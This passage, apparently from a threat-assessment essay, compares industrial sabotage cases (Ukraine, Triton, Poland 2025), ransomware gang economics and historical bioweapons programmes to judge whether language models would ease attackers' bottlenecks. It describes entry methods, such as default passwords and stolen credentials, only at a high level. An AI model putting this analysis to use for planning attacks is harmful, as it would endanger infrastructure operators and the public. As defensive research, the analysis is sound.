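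The attackers may also have wanted the second attack to do much more than cause a blackout. They included a tool for disabling protective relays, the devices that disconnect equipment when something goes wrong. Dragos, an industrial security company, later reassessed the incident and described the blackout as only the first step in an attack on those protections. If the tool had worked, operators hurrying to end the blackout might have restored power to unprotected equipment. But a programming mistake made the tool send its traffic to the wrong addresses, and Slowik describes it as effectively useless.

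That mistake makes the 2016 attack weaker evidence that code doesn't matter. A careful reviewer could have found it by reading the program, and language models now review code well. A test on a single relay would probably have revealed it too. Nobody knows whether a corrected version would have damaged anything, because the rest of the plan depended on how the operators reacted.

Malware also has the advantage of being reusable, which a comparison of two nights cannot show. Dragos' *CRASHOVERRIDE* describes the program as a framework for attacking grids in other countries, whereas the 2015 method needs people who have learned each company's consoles. The record since then is mixed. In 2022 the group usually blamed for the Ukrainian blackouts caused another, and the security company Mandiant found that it had again used functions already present in the control system. Mandiant thought the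 attackers might have developed the industrial part of the operation in as little as two months.

### Triton

The 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia, known as Triton or Trisis, is the other case in which a mistake in the code seems to have mattered. Electric Energy Online dates it to August. The attackers targeted the plant's safety system, which is separate from the ordinary controls and shuts the process down when conditions become dangerous. The CyberWire describes a familiar intrusion in which the attackers collected passwords on the office network, moved through the control networks and used more stolen passwords to reach the safety system. FireEye, a security company that investigated, later reported that the attackers had been in the plant's networks for almost a year before they reached the workstation used to program the safety system.

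They installed their malware soon after that. FireEye inferred that they had built and tested it in advance, which would have required equipment and software that are not widely available. The malware still contained an error that made the safety system shut down the plant. According to a US indictment published in 2022, there were two emergency shutdowns. Cary and Cebul argue that without the error, the attackers would have gained access to the safety controllers and could have caused physical damage.

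The bug may not have been the only thing that prevented a disaster, because disabling a safety system does not by itself make a plant explode. The attackers would also have had to push the process into a dangerous state, and public accounts do not establish that they knew how. The malware was also hard to reuse. About 18,000 other sites had the same safety device, but Cary and Cebul note that attackers would have had to modify the program for each new target.

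### Poland, December 2025

On 29 December 2025, during freezing weather, attackers struck at least thirty wind and solar sites in Poland, two combined heat and power plants, and a manufacturing company. The *Energy Sector Incident Report*, published a month later by CERT Polska, the country's computer emergency response team, describes most of this.

The attackers entered the wind and solar sites through internet-facing remote-access devices. They used default passwords to log in to much of the equipment and damaged the controllers that connect each site to the grid operator. The operators lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept generating. CERT Polska found that the attackers had enough access to risk disrupting generation as well, though losing all thirty sites would not have destabilised the Polish grid. Dragos' *Poland Power Grid Attack Targets Distributed Energy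 Facilities* concludes that this kind of access could allow attackers to disrupt operations if they learned more about particular sites or reached many more of them at once.

Polish politicians disagreed about how serious the attack was. The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack* quotes a senior minister as saying the attack came "very close" to causing a blackout. The prime minister, Donald Tusk, said the system was never at risk. The technical findings support Tusk, at least for the wind and solar sites.

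The larger of the two heat plants serves almost half a million customers. Intruders were active in its network from March to July and again late in the year, although CERT Polska could not confirm that they were the same people both times. They were particularly interested in industrial systems. On 29 December they launched a wiper, a program that destroys data, but the plant's security software stopped it on more than a hundred machines. They tried a slightly modified version the same day, and it also failed.

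This episode can be read as evidence that code was the bottleneck or that it wasn't. The attackers could evidently produce a new version of their program within hours, so they were not short of code. But the program did nothing to evade antivirus software, and a better one might have got through, so they may have lacked good code.

At the manufacturing company, the attackers used another wiper. A language model had probably written part of it. The investigators pointed to nonsensical comments in the code and a style that did not match the rest of the script. The wiper's method of ruining files was slower in practice than overwriting them completely, although it looked quick.

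The attack on the smaller heat plant, which serves about 50,000 residents, did shut down a steam turbine and the water treatment system. According to CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*, the attackers started from a wind farm, crossed a private mobile data network and reached a controller at the plant that still had its default password. They explored the plant's network for a week and caused the shutdown on 29 December by stopping several controllers and locking the staff out of them. The staff at first thought a contractor had made a mistake, and CERT Polska needed more than three months to work out what had happened.

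The staff reset the controllers and loaded backups, starting while the attackers were still in the network. Nobody lost heat or electricity. The attackers also failed to connect to some of the plant's motor drives, most likely because their reconnaissance was incomplete. The most original part of the attack was its entry through a private mobile network. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes it as the first known case of attackers reaching an industrial network this way.

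What the case shows depends on who carried out the campaign. Dragos attributed it, with moderate confidence, to the group it holds responsible for Crashoverride. CERT Polska instead found links to a group associated with Russia's FSB security service, and in July 2026 Britain and the EU formally blamed the FSB. If Dragos is right, the attackers did not cause a blackout despite a decade of experience with power grids. If the governments are right, attackers with no publicly known record of destructive attacks stopped a turbine.

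### The attacks compared

| Attack | Entry to effect | Specially written | Learned or rehearsed | Outcome | What went wrong for the attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet | About 6 months from the 2009 release, after years of preparation | Worm and controller code | Tests on enrichment machinery | Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges | The worm spread widely and researchers found it |
| Ukraine 2015 | More than 6 months | Firmware for substation equipment, modified wiper | Three grid management systems, methods probably tested | 225,000 customers without power for up to 6 hours | Companies switched to manual operation |
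| Ukraine 2016 | About 2 to 11 months | Malware for grid equipment, relay tool | Layout of the control network, information from 2015 | Part of Kyiv without power for about an hour | Relay tool did not work, operators restored power quickly |
| Triton 2017 | Almost a year to reach the safety workstation | Malware for one type of safety system | Probably tested on similar equipment | Emergency shutdowns, no lasting damage | Error in the malware triggered the safety system |
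| Poland: wind and solar sites | At least 3 weeks at some sites | Corrupted firmware, wiper | Network scans | Operators lost contact, generation continued | Damage did not affect generation |
| Poland: larger heat plant | Weeks, or up to 9 months | Wiper | Months of reconnaissance | No loss of supply | Security software blocked the wiper |
| Poland: smaller heat plant | 11 days inside the plant | Apparently only scripts | A week of exploring the network | Turbine stopped briefly, no loss of supply | Staff reloaded backups |

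Attackers who spend nine months in a network have not necessarily done nine months of work. The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months* reports eleven days of reconnaissance at the smaller Polish plant, but the logs recorded activity on only a few of them. The attackers may have been waiting for the holidays or cold weather. In 2015, three companies with three different systems lost power almost simultaneously, which is better evidence than elapsed time for the judgement that reconnaissance was those attackers' main strength.

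In the Ukrainian and Polish attacks, the attackers mostly used passwords to get in and move around. They saved their specially written code for the end, to cause the damage or slow the recovery. Expert code therefore does not look like the bottleneck for entry or the crossing to OT in these cases. It is more plausibly the bottleneck at the later stages, where better code might have changed the outcome in three of the table's seven rows. Correct code might have done so in Ukraine in 2016 and in Saudi Arabia, and a stealthier wiper might have done so at the larger Polish plant.

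For the two attacks on industrial equipment, the code has to work on that equipment. A model can find a mistake that is visible in the program, but it can't predict from the program alone how an unfamiliar safety system will respond. Someone has to test the code on the equipment, so attackers with better code will often still need access to the hardware and the money to buy it.

Almost no attackers succeeded at the last stage, sustaining the effect. In every case except Stuxnet, attackers who disrupted the process could not keep it down for more than a few hours, or did no lasting damage to it. Stuxnet's attackers rehearsed the most and did the most lasting harm. It is unclear how much the rehearsal contributed, because they also had more money than most, kept the operation secret for months and had a target full of fragile machines.

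### Lindsay, Slayton and Maschmeyer

Political scientists have tried to explain why attacks like these are rare and often disappointing. Jon Lindsay's *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) disputes the idea that cyber weapons let the weak threaten the strong. Stuxnet needed intelligence about a secret plant, engineers who understood enrichment and somewhere to test the result. Lindsay argues that this favours powerful states, and that even they delayed Iran's programme only modestly and temporarily. On his account, making code easier to write would not help a weak attacker much, because they would still lack the intelligence and the test site. But the argument relies heavily on one unusually ambitious operation, and attackers who only want to turn something off have much less to learn.

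In *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017), Rebecca Slayton argues that the cost of a cyber operation, for both attackers and defenders, depends mainly on how skilfully organisations create and manage complex technology. Attackers often succeed because defenders manage their systems badly and because attackers usually have simpler goals. Precise physical effects are harder to achieve, and she concludes that Stuxnet very likely cost the attackers much more than it cost Iran. She also found that both sides probably valued the outcome at far more than they spent, so a lower cost might not have changed the decision to attack. Her explanation fits the Polish cases well. It was easy to get into the wind farms because nobody had changed the default passwords, but backups made it difficult to keep a turbine out of action.

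Lennart Maschmeyer argues in *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) that attackers have to trade off speed, intensity and control. They work by secretly turning a target's own systems against it. If they hurry, they learn less about those systems, so they do less damage or lose control of what happens. A larger effect takes more time and increases the risk that somebody notices them or that something goes wrong. He examined five disruptive operations against Ukraine, including both blackouts, and found that these trade-offs limited the strategic value of all five.

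The attack on the smaller Polish plant looks like a good example of the trade-off, since the attackers were quick and their effect was brief. But the theory is hard to test, because whether an operation fell short depends on what the attackers wanted, and they rarely say. Attackers who caused a one-hour blackout failed if they meant to wreck a transmission station, but may have succeeded if they wanted to frighten a government. The trade-off also depends on how quickly people can learn an unfamiliar system. Cary and Cebul expected in 2020 that machine learning models of an industrial process would reduce the number of failed attacks by advanced groups without improving attacks by less sophisticated groups. Training such a model requires operating data from the plant, which the attackers would first have to steal.

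### Small effects on badly protected equipment

All three explanations concern attackers who want a substantial effect. An attacker who will settle for a small one can skip most of the learning. In November 2023, hackers took over a controller at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and US officials blamed poor password security and equipment exposed to the internet. The staff switched to manual control, and the water supply was unaffected. In April 2025, hackers opened a valve at a dam in Bremanger, Norway, releasing about 500 litres of water a second for four hours. Nobody was hurt. The Norwegian security service blamed pro-Russian hackers.

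These attackers did not need to understand much about hydraulics, because they found a control that anyone could reach and changed a setting. Intruders may even disrupt a plant without meaning to. Cary and Cebul mention a spying program that reportedly triggered an emergency shutdown at an industrial plant in 2014.

Attackers who don't understand an industrial process can't predict what their attack will do to it. In December 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners warned that pro-Russian hacktivists were attacking exposed industrial devices, often without understanding the processes they were trying to disrupt. Such attackers usually cause a nuisance, but occasionally they may cause something worse for reasons they did not foresee, so a threat model that assumes unskilled attackers can't cause physical harm is wrong.

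States exploit the same weaknesses. In July 2026, the United States and a dozen allies warned that operators from the FSB's Centre 16 were scanning the internet for devices with default or weak credentials, The Record reports. Small energy sites are attractive targets because, as Dragos points out, they are numerous, often have little money for security, and may share a standard configuration that lets attackers repeat the same attack.

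In industrial attacks, easily produced code and agents that can run continuously could matter most for repeating the same steps on many targets. The attackers in Poland had automated at least part of the damage at the wind and solar sites, though clumsily. If an attempt failed on one device, they did not continue to the next ones in that part of the network. Better automation would have fixed that without requiring them to know more about wind turbines. Thirty sites were too few to endanger the Polish grid even if all of them had stopped generating, but an attacker who could reach several hundred would have less need to understand any one of them.

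## Ransomware operations, stage by stage

After locking a hospital's computers, a ransomware gang still has to get the hospital to pay, whereas a saboteur who wants a blackout has finished once the lights go out. The gang's technical work is easier than that of the attackers at Natanz or the Saudi plant, because locking files works in much the same way at a hospital as at a law firm, and the gang doesn't need to know how either is run.

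*From Ransomware to Ransom War* (Smeets, 2024) traces how ransomware grew from one person's experiment into organised crime. The Kirkus review of Smeets's 2025 book, *Ransom War*, describes a professional market in which recognised brands rent out ransomware and handle the technical details for the criminals who sign up.

### Who does what, and what it costs

Developers write the program that locks the files. They also run the websites where victims negotiate and where the gang publishes stolen data. Other criminals, called affiliates, rent the program and websites for a share of the ransom. They break into a company's network, or buy entry from an initial access broker, then spread through the network, copy data and lock machines. The operation also needs people to negotiate with the victim and to turn the cryptocurrency into spendable money, though one person may do several of these jobs.

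Most published cost figures come from the internal chats of the Conti gang, which leaked in 2022, and from companies that trace cryptocurrency. In the table below, the salaries come from Krebs on Security (2022), journalist Brian Krebs's news site, and the negotiators' commission comes from Check Point Research's *Leaks of Conti Ransomware Group* (2022). In *Money Over Morals* (2023), Gray, Cable and colleagues worked out how Conti split ransoms with its affiliates. The price of entry comes from The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*.

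| Stage | How attackers get it | Known cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware and websites | Salaried staff write and run them, affiliates rent them | Mostly $1,000 to $2,000 a month per employee; affiliates give up 5% to 40% of each ransom, most often 20% |
| Entry to a network | Affiliates find a way in or buy one from a broker | About $1,400 on average in 2023, $439 in 2026 |
| Spreading, copying data, locking machines | Affiliates or salaried hackers do the work | Affiliates keep the rest of the ransom, most often 80% |
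| Negotiation | Affiliates or specialist staff | 0.5% to 1% of the ransom at Conti |
| Laundering | Exchanges and specialist services | No good public figure |

The median ransom payment in 2024 was $155,257, according to *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), an analysis by FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office. The developers' 20% share of that is about $31,000, or seventy times the average price of entry. This is weaker evidence that code is the scarce ingredient than it seems, because an affiliate pays for entry whether or not it leads to a ransom, but pays the developers only when a victim pays. The 20% also covers the websites and the use of a name victims recognize, so it doesn't show how much the program itself is worth.

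Access to victims' networks is cheap partly because too much of it is for sale. The Record quotes Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm, on an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, found that access brokers received about $14 million in 2025, less than 2% of the ransoms it traced that year. Laundering doesn't seem to have held Conti back much either. Gray and colleagues found that its members sent millions of dollars to mainstream exchanges that check their customers' identities, which was careless but evidently worked for a while.

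### How Conti spent its money

In February 2022 Conti declared its support for the Russian government, and a Ukrainian security researcher responded by publishing its internal chats. Gray and colleagues used Bitcoin addresses from 168,000 of these messages to trace $31.2 million in expenses. At least $21.9 million went to pay, and another $5.4 million went to addresses that staff used for both pay and expenses. Reimbursements for purchases such as servers and software came to $3.8 million. The ransoms they could link to Conti totalled $77.9 million, including the affiliates' shares. The true total is probably much higher, since Chainalysis estimated that Conti took in $180 million in 2021 alone.

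One manager, known as Mango, listed the monthly salaries for his part of the organisation. It had 52 people in the main team, 16 reverse engineers (who take software apart to see how it works), six researchers, four people who gathered public information and three in a new team. Together they cost $146,294 a month, or about $1,800 each. A year of those salaries is less than a fifth of the $9.5 million paid in the largest single ransom that Gray and colleagues identified.

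The budget does not break down the main team, so it is harder to say how many of them wrote code. Krebs on Security reports that Conti had 62 employees in mid-July 2021, most of them low-level coders and software testers, and 87 by the end of the month. This hiring is the best evidence in the leak that code mattered, because a gang with all the code it wanted would not have hired dozens of people to produce and test more. The work was also repetitive, since testers had to recheck the malware every few hours as antivirus software changed, and people kept leaving. Conti's leader wanted to hire another hundred coders, although he planned to put most of them in the teams that broke into companies.

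A language model could do much of this work now, but the money it would have saved Conti was small next to the ransoms, because programmers were cheap. Conti found them through ordinary Russian job sites, and Krebs on Security describes a recruitment department that spent thousands of dollars a month on subscriptions to such sites. Some recruits did not know what they were working on. Check Point Research describes a programmer who built server software for Trickbot, the malware that Conti used to get into networks. When he became curious, his manager told him the software was for analysing advertising.

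The payroll also leaves out many of the people who carried out attacks. Affiliates worked for a share of the ransom, and Conti's own hackers reported to a different manager, who ran physical offices for them. The hackers had less time off than the coders and were on call even at New Year, because a break-in could fail if nobody followed it up before the victim noticed.

Conti had plenty of ways into companies, but it repeatedly lost control of machines it had already infected because somebody had forgotten to pay a bill. In one message, an employee asks for $960 to renew servers and other services that are about to expire. Gray and colleagues concluded that the most important members were the managers who coordinated the work, paid salaries and approved expenses. They based this partly on who sent the most messages, which may overstate the managers' importance because coordinating work involves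 sending a lot of them. Still, better code would not have prevented the missed payments, whereas an AI agent might have, which is a reason not to assume that models help only with programming.

In 2025 the internal chats of another gang, Black Basta, leaked too. They contain hundreds of links to a business directory, which suggests that its members put real effort into choosing victims. According to FinCEN, US financial institutions reported 171 incidents involving Black Basta between 2022 and 2024, worth $137.7 million, and 202 involving a type of ransomware called Phobos, worth only $13.3 million. Both programs could lock files, but Black Basta earned about twelve times as much per incident, presumably because it attacked richer victims or had more to threaten them with.

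### What happened when the code became free

In 2021 someone leaked the working code of a gang called Babuk. Conti's code and chats leaked in 2022, and that year a disgruntled affiliate published the builder for LockBit, a tool that produces customised copies of the gang's ransomware. Criminals could now get for free the kind of code that affiliates had been renting for a fifth of every ransom. If a lack of code had been holding them back, the leaks should have led to a lasting rise in successful attacks.

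The number of ransomware groups did rise, and the leaked code relieved a real shortage of expertise. The Record's *A ransomware source code leak spawned at least 10 'Babuk' imitators* quotes Allan Liska of the security company Recorded Future, whose team found more than 150 "new" groups in 2022, most of them using code stolen from Conti or another gang, REvil. The team found 88 "new" variants in the first four months of 2023, again mostly recycled. SentinelLABS's *Hypervisor Ransomware* identified ten families based on Babuk's code and found that the leak helped attackers who might otherwise have lacked the expertise to target Linux systems. Even Conti, which had many coders, had trouble getting its own Linux ransomware to work, and SentinelLABS found Babuk's code in some of its attempts.

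The newcomers mostly made very little money. Cisco Talos, a security research group, found that many of those using leaked code demanded between $3.50 and $4,390, while well-known gangs typically demanded millions. One exception was RA Group, which used Babuk's code against manufacturers, wealth managers and drug companies in several countries. Dark Reading's *Cybercriminals Harness Leaked LockBit Builder in Wave of New Attacks* describes another, a user of the LockBit builder who asked for $3 million. The security company Kaspersky examined 396 programs made with that builder, and 77 appeared to come from people with no connection to LockBit.

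The next table covers ransomware as a whole. The payments are Chainalysis's estimates, taken from IBM's *Ransomware payouts hit all-time high, but that's not the whole story* for 2021 to 2023 and from The Record for later years. Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's figures for the share of victims who paid. The last column counts incidents that financial institutions reported to FinCEN. Very few of those reports concern victims who refused to pay, so the column is a rough count of successful extortion in the United States.

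| Year | Total payments | Share of victims who paid | Incidents reported to FinCEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $983 million | – | 1,403 |
| 2022 | $567 million | 78.9% | 1,206 |
| 2023 | $1.1 billion | 72.2% | 1,512 |
| 2024 | $892 million | 63.8% | 1,476 |
| 2025 | $820 million so far | 28.8% | – |

Ransom payments fell in the year after the Babuk source code leaked, reached a record in 2023 and then fell again. Reported incidents were only 5% higher in 2024 than in 2021. This suggests that free code did not remove the main obstacle.

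But other events make the effect of the leaks hard to isolate. Russia invaded Ukraine in the same month as the Conti leak, and many of the gangs had members in both countries. IBM mentions war fatigue, police action and a scarcity of talent among the top groups, and any of these could have hidden an increase caused by the leaks. The estimates are also subject to revision. ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023* notes that Chainalysis later raised its figure for 2022 by 24%.

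The 2023 record could also be a delayed effect, since the Babuk-based families appeared mainly from the second half of 2022. But most of the money seems to have gone to gangs that didn't rely on Babuk's code. ALPHV (also called BlackCat), LockBit, Black Basta and Hive had built their own versions of the tool that others were copying from Babuk. According to FinCEN, those four took about $880 million of the $2.1 billion total between 2022 and 2024, though some of LockBit's share may belong to outsiders who used the leaked builder. Akira, the gang with the most reported incidents, may have grown out of Conti. *Showing the Receipts* (2024), a study of ransomware payments, cites an investigation titled *Conti and Akira: Chained Together*. If the two are linked in this way, Akira may have benefited from Conti's code, but it may also have inherited people who knew how to run a gang.

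The biggest limitation is that attackers could already rent ransomware. For an affiliate who kept 80% of each ransom, free code could raise income by at most 25%. Free code made a larger difference to people whom no gang would accept as an affiliate, who were probably the ones asking for a few hundred dollars. Sophos' *Junk gun ransomware* describes similar individuals, who use cheap standalone ransomware against small businesses and sometimes do the whole attack themselves.

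The leaks also included only some of the code an attack needs. A program that locks files does not help attackers get into a network. According to Google Cloud, attackers got in through software flaws, or probably did, in a third of the ransomware cases its Mandiant investigators handled in 2025. Language models can help find such flaws, so they may have effects that the leaks did not.

### Ireland, Colonial Pipeline and Change Healthcare

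In March 2021 an employee of Ireland's health service opened a spreadsheet attached to a fraudulent email. Hackers from the Conti gang then spent eight weeks in the network before encrypting its systems on 14 May. Hospitals cancelled outpatient appointments, and the service did not restore all its systems until 21 September. Krebs on Security puts the cost at more than $600 million. Ireland refused to pay, so Conti earned no ransom even though its code and hackers had done everything it needed. Within a week, the gang handed over the decryption key for free, though it still threatened to publish the data.

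The attack on Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the US East Coast, took about a week. Affiliates of a gang called DarkSide logged in with a stolen password for an old remote-access account that did not require a second proof of identity. They were in the network by 29 April 2021, and their ransom note appeared on 7 May. They had reached only the office systems, but the company shut the pipeline as a precaution. It paid about $4.4 million in bitcoin, most of which the US government recovered a month later. The attackers' problem was that they had attracted too much attention. President Biden threatened action against ransomware networks, and Gray and colleagues report that three criminal forums then banned advertisements for ransomware.

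Change Healthcare processes payments for a large part of the American health system. In February 2024 an affiliate of ALPHV logged in to a remote-access portal with stolen credentials, again without needing a second proof of identity. Nine days later the affiliate locked the company's systems. Its parent company paid $22 million. ALPHV's leaders then disappeared with the money, and the affiliate complained that they had cheated him. A second gang soon demanded another payment for the same data.

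Better code would not have helped the attackers much in any of these cases. A stolen password was enough to get into two of the companies, and an email was enough to get into the health service. A model could have written the email, but it could not have supplied the passwords. The gangs ran into trouble later, when a government refused to pay, police recovered ransom money, and partners stole from each other.

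### More attacks, less money

Claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025, while payments fell by 8%. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to reach about $900 million as it traces more payments, so income may have been flat. Either way, the gangs earned much less per attack.

A gang's income is the number of attacks times the share of victims who pay times the average payment. With 50% more attacks and a payment rate that fell from 63.8% to 28.8%, the number of payments would have dropped by about a third. The total fell only 8%, so the average payment must have risen by roughly 36%. The calculation is rough because gangs announce many of the attacks themselves and can invent or exaggerate them.

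Other sources give different figures for how often victims pay. Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026* found that 48% of organisations whose data had been encrypted paid the ransom, close to the average for the past four years. Some gangs no longer encrypt anything and only threaten to publish what they have stolen. Unit 42's *Out of the Crypt* found encryption in 78% of extortion cases in 2025, down from around 90% or more. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), which draws on the cases the company handles, reports that only 15% of victims of data theft alone paid in the second quarter of 2026. But the shift away from encryption is too small to explain the fall in Chainalysis's figures. If 48% of encrypted victims pay and 15% of the others do, reducing encryption from 90% of cases to 78% lowers the overall rate by only four percentage points.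 The figures probably differ mostly because each source counts different victims.

Coveware also found that the overall payment rate fell to a record low that quarter. The average payment nevertheless rose by 176% in three months, to $1.88 million, while the median fell by half to $150,000. A few very large payments raised the average, and a gang called Silent Ransom was behind many of them. It extorts law firms by stealing their confidential files, which it can do without ransomware. Its members phone employees and pretend to be IT support, and in some cases they have walked into the offices and persuaded staff to let them use a computer.

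Police takedowns reduced income much more than they reduced attacks. The FBI disrupted ALPHV in December 2023, and British and American police seized LockBit's systems two months later. In 2024, FinCEN recorded 2% fewer incidents, while payments fell by about a third, from $1.1 billion to $734 million. The affiliates carried on, and Coveware's *Ransomware actors pivot away from major brands in Q2 2024* (2024) reports a sharp rise in extortionists working alone, who made up 10% of cases that quarter. Two years later they were the largest category, at 17%. Free code had been available since 2021, so the timing suggests they left the gangs because they had lost confidence in them. Coveware's *The organizational structure of ransomware threat actor groups is evolving* (2025) cites infighting, deception, lost profits and the exposure of affiliates' identities as causes.

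Leaked code does make it easier to leave a gang. *Ransom Who*, which describes how the gangs have splintered, mentions a group that started in June 2026 with LockBit's code, nearly four years after LockBit's builder leaked. Bad code can also cost a group money, because victims may not have to pay. Chainalysis notes that many of the small groups use poorly designed ransomware, which victims can undo without paying. A language model could help those groups write better code.

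It would be harder for a model to make ransomware gangs trustworthy. A victim who pays is relying on the gang's promise to unlock the files or delete the stolen data. When police seized LockBit's systems, they found data that the gang had promised to delete. *Inside LockBit* (2025), a study of negotiation chats from a later leak, found several victims who had paid and still could not recover their files. In June 2026 a software company called Klue reportedly paid a gang to delete its customers' data, but it then emerged that a second gang had kept samples. Coveware thinks victims now refuse to pay partly because they have learned from cases like these. Companies have also become better at recovering on their own, and regulators discourage payment.

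This also helps explain the results of the leaks. Newcomers got a program that could lock files, but not rich victims or a reputation for keeping their word. The bottleneck appears to be getting victims to pay, which depends on whom the gang has attacked, what it has stolen and whether the victim believes it. A model can write persuasive messages in any language and could help a gang work out which stolen files would be most embarrassing, but it can't easily persuade a company with good backups that it needs a decryption key.

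However, the criminals' income is a poor measure of the harm they cause. The Irish health service paid no ransom but lost months of normal operation. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did more than $2.5 billion in economic damage, about three times the payments Chainalysis traced to all ransomware gangs that year. A threat model for hospitals and factories needs to include what limits the number of attacks, which may differ from what limits income.

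Attackers can get code free or rent it, and they can buy access to a network for a few hundred dollars. The work inside the network still takes skilled people hours or days for each victim. Coveware still describes most of the intrusions it sees as "hands-on-keyboard", and attackers moved from machine to machine in 76% of its cases in the second quarter of 2026. If there are more footholds for sale than people able to exploit them, skilled labour is the most likely limit on how many organisations gangs can attack. An agent that could do this work reliably would raise the number of attacks even if ever fewer victims paid.

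## Biological weapons programmes, stage by stage

The biological weapons programmes that historians have studied had to carry out most of their stages themselves, whereas a ransomware affiliate can rent the software, buy access to a network and pay someone else to launder the money. The stages of a weapons programme are acquiring an agent (the microbe or toxin that does the harm), production, scale-up, stabilisation, testing and delivery, and somebody has to organise them all.

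Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley interviewed former Soviet and American weapons scientists about this work and drew on the interviews for her book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014). In a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she recalls asking a Russian scientist whether terrorists could make an anthrax weapon. He said it would be easy. She then asked him to go through the whole process, and at each stage he thought of something else the terrorists would have to know, or another specialist they would need. By the end he had changed his mind. American veterans changed their minds in the same way. This is only an anecdote, and the interviewer had a view of her own, but it suggests why people who think about one stage tend to be more alarmed than people who think about all of them.

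### The Soviet programme

Ouagrham-Gormley's main example in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* is an anthrax weapon that a Russian institute designed and a plant at Stepnogorsk, in Kazakhstan, had to produce. By her account, the plant received extensive written protocols and samples of the agent, yet took five years to produce the weapon. The staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the original designers came to work alongside them. They then spent three more years experimenting to adapt the process to the plant, local conditions and their own knowledge. The resulting weapon differed from the original design. A Soviet smallpox weapon also needed its designers on site before another facility could produce it.

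She infers that nobody can use written instructions effectively without the tacit knowledge behind them. Stepnogorsk is good evidence for this, because the plant had state funding, technical staff, the full instructions and the material itself, so a lack of instructions can't explain the delay.

It is less clear how much of the delay came from missing know-how. The three years of adaptation appear to fall within the five. If they do, the staff spent more time on their own experiments than on waiting to learn from the designers. The record does not show how much of that time better advice in writing would have saved. Stepnogorsk was also manufacturing for a superpower's arsenal, a far bigger job than a terrorist group would attempt.

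Skill in civilian biology didn't transfer quickly to weapons work either. In the 1970s another new Soviet facility recruited leading virologists from a nearby university. According to the Hear This Idea interview, they needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced weapons scientists to train them. American scientists, who had no such teachers when their programme began, told Ouagrham-Gormley that it took them about two decades to feel they knew their agents well enough. These are recollections of when people felt ready, and professionals may set that standard high. She also mentions research that found it takes five to ten years to turn a civilian physicist into a nuclear weapons physicist, so the problem is not unique to biology.

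The Americans had trouble with organisation as well. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016) is a debate between Ouagrham-Gormley and reviewers of her book. One reviewer, Philip Egert, notes that after almost three decades the United States could research, produce and test biological weapons but had none that suited its armed forces. Better scientific text would not have fixed the causes Ouagrham-Gormley identifies, which are poor coordination, repeated reorganisation and a lack of political interest. The programme had nobody to keep politicians informed and the money coming, so projects stopped and started.

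### Aum Shinrikyo

The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo had money, members with scientific training and years in which the police mostly left it alone. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks it worked more like a state than like most terrorist groups. It tried to make both chemical and biological weapons. Its nerve agent, sarin, killed 20 people and made thousands ill in two attacks, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Its several attempts to release biological agents caused no known deaths.

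The fullest account of the biological effort is *Aum Shinrikyo*, by Yuki, Hough and colleagues (2011). Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, led their team, which interviewed and corresponded with former leaders of the sect. NTI's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* reports that some of these leaders were on death row and that earlier writers had paid the biological effort little attention.

Danzig's explanation begins with skill. Global Security Newswire's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes him as saying that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a properly trained chemist can follow a recipe. The sect's chief biologist was working outside the specialism he had trained in. The sect also had organisational problems, as senior members ran the weapons projects themselves and exaggerated their progress to please its founder, Shoko Asahara. Danzig's team called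 the police "remarkably lax", but even occasional police activity frightened the sect into shelving its programmes several times.

Comparing Aum's work on sarin with its work on biological agents is more informative than comparing two separate groups, because the same leaders, with the same money, motives and need for secrecy, succeeded with sarin and failed with biological agents. That makes it harder to blame the biological failure on Aum's strange beliefs or bad management alone. The comparison is still imperfect, since different people did the work and the chemists had practical advantages besides any difference between chemistry and biology.

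Ouagrham-Gormley puts more weight on organisation. She groups Aum with the secret programmes of Iraq and South Africa, which she thinks failed partly because of how they kept their work secret. Such programmes tend to choose people for loyalty over competence and to keep them apart so that nobody can reveal much, but this separation also stops them from learning from each other. Aum lost tacit knowledge when it moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji for security reasons.

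Danzig found the same history much less comforting. He was struck that Aum kept returning to biological weapons after so many mistakes, and he compared the danger from such groups to Russian roulette, in which most of the chambers are empty. Bleek, in *CNS Issue Brief*, also concludes that repeated failure did not deter the sect. Repeated attempts improve the odds only if each one has some chance of working, and we can't tell from the record whether any of Aum's did.

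### The 2001 anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted letters containing anthrax to American news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Bleek counts the letters and Aum's programme as the only two known efforts of their kind by anyone other than a state.

The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist, had made and sent the letters alone. Ivins had spent decades on anthrax vaccines at the US Army's biodefence laboratory in Maryland. He died by suicide in 2008 before prosecutors charged him, so no court tested the evidence. Some of his colleagues did not believe he could have done it. The FBI had earlier pursued another scientist, whom the government later cleared and paid a settlement. In 2011 a panel of the US National Research Council found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come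 from.

If the FBI was right, Ivins did alone and in secret what a rich sect could not, which is evidence that a biological attack doesn't always require a team. But he had a career's worth of practice, a laboratory and authorised access to the agent, so the case doesn't show that skill is unimportant. He would have learned little from a language model. If the FBI was wrong, we can conclude much less from the case, because nobody knows what training the real attacker had.

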